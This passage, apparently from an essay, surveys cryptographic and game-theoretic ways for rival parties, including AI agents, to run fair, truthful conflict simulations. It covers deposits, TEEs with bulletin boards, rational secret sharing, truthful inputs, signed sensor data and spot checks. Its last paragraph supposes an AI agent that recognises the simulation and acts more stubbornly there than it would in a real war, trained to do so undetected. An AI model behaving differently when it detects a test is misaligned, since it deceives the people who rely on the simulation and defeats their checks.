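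*Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness (2004)* gets around Cleve's theorem by letting the protocol depend on how long the cheating party's program runs. Rivals would have trouble using this approach safely, because each has a reason to hide how much computing power it has.

### Deposits and public bulletin boards

Each side could instead put down a deposit and forfeit it if they quit. In the example of the draw, B gets nothing by accepting a loss and 20 by quitting and fighting, so a deposit slightly above 20 would deter B from quitting. The deposit has to be larger if B can also profit from knowing the verdict while A doesn't. Choudhuri and colleagues note that the value of such knowledge may be impossible to estimate. A program on a public blockchain can hold the deposit and pay it to A if B misses a deadline, so A doesn't need a court to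 collect it.

Choudhuri and colleagues propose a way to achieve complete fairness with a public bulletin board, which gives anyone who posts on it a proof of publication:

1. Each side runs the same program in its own TEE, and the two TEEs agree on a secret key.
2. Each side picks a random number. Together the two numbers form a release token.
3. The sides run an ordinary MPC protocol, which gives them the verdict encrypted under the secret key.
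4. They exchange their random numbers.
5. Each TEE decrypts the verdict only if it receives proof that someone has posted the full token on the board before a deadline.

If B takes A's number and then quits, B still has to post the token to read the verdict. A can then copy the token and its proof from the board and decrypt the verdict too. If nobody posts the token in time, neither side learns anything.

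If B extracts the key from its own TEE with an attack such as TEE.fail, it can read the verdict without telling A. It can't read A's plans, because neither side's plans ever enter the TEEs.

The board also has to be reliable. Choudhuri and colleagues tested their system with Bitcoin's test network, where a proof was six consecutive blocks. On the main network in 2017, forging such a proof would have cost about $170,000 in lost mining income, far less than a province is worth. A board that signs its entries avoids this weakness, but the signers could secretly give B a proof without publishing the token. A also needs its own access to the board, and *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) points out that some blockchains restrict who can read or write on them.

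### Fairness without a court

| Remedy | Verdicts it covers | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair comparison | Which of two scores is higher, with few possible scores | Cryptography alone |
| Hidden decisive round | Short verdicts, with a small chance of unfairness | Cryptography and many rounds |
| Gradual release | Any | Similar computing power |
| Deposits | Any | An outside holder and a good estimate of what quitting is worth |
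| TEEs and a bulletin board | Any | An independent board and unbroken TEEs |

Two AI agents with no court above them could use the first two methods without outside help. The hidden round is the more useful of the two, because most realistic war models do more than compare scores. Deposits and bulletin boards don't need a court either, but they need outsiders whom neither side can bribe or coerce. A blockchain with operators in many countries might be good enough. States with a jointly guarded site can more simply have both delegations watch the same screen.

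### When self-interest is enough

The cryptographic definitions make no assumptions about why a party cheats. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, instead assume that each party's first priority is to learn the result and its second is for as few others as possible to learn it.

With these preferences, nobody wants to reveal a share. If all parties send their shares simultaneously, sending one can't affect what its sender receives, but it may help the others. Repeating the exchange doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody will send a share in that round, so nobody has a reason to send one in the round before, and so on back to the start. For two parties who each hold one share, Halpern and Teague prove that no procedure works, even one without a fixed end. They use a strict test of rationality, which repeatedly eliminates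 any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They note that their impossibility result for procedures with a fixed end does not hold under some other definitions of equilibrium.

They found a procedure for three parties that passes the test. In each attempt, every party secretly picks a 1 with probability α and a 0 otherwise. The parties then compute the XOR of the three bits without revealing them. If the XOR is 1, each party that picked a 1 must send its share. A party that picked a 1 can't tell whether all three did or only it did. If it holds back its share and the others picked 0, they notice and stop for good, so nobody learns the result. If everyone follows the procedure but the result isn't revealed, an honest issuer or an MPC protocol creates new shares for another attempt.

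Suppose learning the result along with everyone else is worth 10 to a party, learning it alone is worth 30, and nobody learning it is worth 0. With α = 0.4, a party that holds back its share learns the result alone about 31% of the time. Holding back is therefore worth 9.2 on average, less than the 10 the party gets by being honest. The procedure takes 78 rounds on average. Two rivals would need to add a third party and have a rough idea of how much each of them values learning the result alone.

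The parties also need a reason to run the computation at all. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, criticize an earlier impossibility result because the parties in it had no incentive to take part even if fairness was guaranteed. Two rivals have that incentive if they expect the simulation to help them avoid a war.

### Which functions reward the truth

Malicious security makes each side settle on an input but doesn't ensure that the input is true. In *Non-cooperative computation*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) asked when parties would choose to send their true inputs to a trusted center that announces the result. Like Halpern and Teague's parties, these parties care first about learning the correct result and second about keeping it from the others.

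For functions with a yes-or-no result and one secret bit per party, telling the truth is an equilibrium unless the function has one of two flaws. One flaw is reversibility, which means that one party can always flip the result by flipping its own input. In the north-or-south example, where an attack succeeds only on the undefended side, B can lie about where its troops are and reverse the answer it gets, so B learns the true result while A believes the opposite.

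A function is dominated if a party sometimes knows the result from its own input alone. In the mountain-pass example, if A isn't planning to attack, it already knows that no attack will get through. It can still falsely enter "attack" to mislead B and learn whether the pass is unguarded.

A majority vote among three parties has neither flaw, because a party that lies can't reliably work out the true result. But if there are only two parties with one bit each, every function whose result depends on the inputs has one of these flaws.

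Small payments can fix dominated functions. They can also fix reversible functions if the parties' inputs are statistically related, because the center can then pay each party according to how well its claim fits the others' reports. In a war simulation, the program could compare the number of tanks A declares with the number B's spies have counted, without showing A the count. But B would have a reason to report a low count.

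McGrew, Porter and Shoham add two motives: wanting to hide one's own input and wanting to learn the others'. All four concern information. A side in a conflict simulation also cares what the verdict is, because it receives more territory if it appears stronger.

### Why both sides exaggerate

Suppose A's strength is 60 and B's is 40, and they divide a prize of 100 in proportion to the strengths they enter. The highest possible entry is 100. A's share is then:

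| | B enters 40 | B enters 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A enters 60 | 60 | 37.5 |
| A enters 100 | 71 | 50 |

Each side does better by exaggerating its strength, whatever the other does. If both enter 100, the simulation recommends an even split regardless of their real strengths. In this example, both still do better with an even split than with war, which is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. But if their real strengths were 80 and 20, war would be worth 60 to A, so A would reject an even split. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume in their folk theorem that this problem does not arise.

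False plans are less of a problem than false capabilities. In the Colonel Blotto game, everyone knows that each side has 100 units, and the circuit checks the total. A could enter a plan it doesn't intend to use, but it has no reason to enter a worse one, and it could use a better one in the war. The sides should therefore establish as many of their capabilities as they can in public and keep only their plans secret.

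### Signed data and earlier commitments

When a capability has to stay secret, the circuit can require evidence that the input is true. Halpern and Teague assume that an honest issuer signs every share, so nobody can substitute a false one. A sensor could sign military data in the same way. If a camera in A's depot signs its tank count with a key that A can't access, the circuit can check the signature without showing B the count.

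The signature shows that the camera recorded a number, but A could have filled the depot with inflatable tanks or with real ones borrowed from an ally. If A built the camera itself, it could also have kept a copy of the signing key. Both sides would have to inspect and guard the camera, as they would a TEE. A could also leave out unfavorable readings, so the camera should number each reading and the circuit should reject a list with gaps.

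Weaknesses are harder to certify than weapons. A sensor can show that A has a radar, but it can't show that the radar has no flaw or make A report a flaw that only A knows about.

A commitment ties a side to data it chose earlier. The TEEs in Choudhuri and colleagues' system commit to each side's share of the key, and the MPC protocol stops if a side enters a different share. A could likewise commit to its list of forces every year, and the circuit could accept only that list. This would prevent A from inventing new units once a dispute begins. But if A expects the list to matter one day, it can exaggerate its forces from the start.

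Spot checks would make submitting false inputs riskier. Suppose side A commits to a list of 1,000 units, and inspectors then choose ten at random to inspect. If A has invented 200 of the units, the inspectors have an 89% chance of picking at least one of them. If it has invented 50, the chance falls to 40%. Each inspection also reveals up to ten of A's real units, and the sides still need a penalty for a false list.

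An AI agent can be checked more directly than an army, because a TEE can attest that the agent now in command has the same hash as the copy in the simulation. But A could replace the agent after the verdict. The agent might also recognize the simulation and keep fighting where it would surrender in a real war, since looking stubborn wins territory for A. A could train it to do this, and the hashes would still match.
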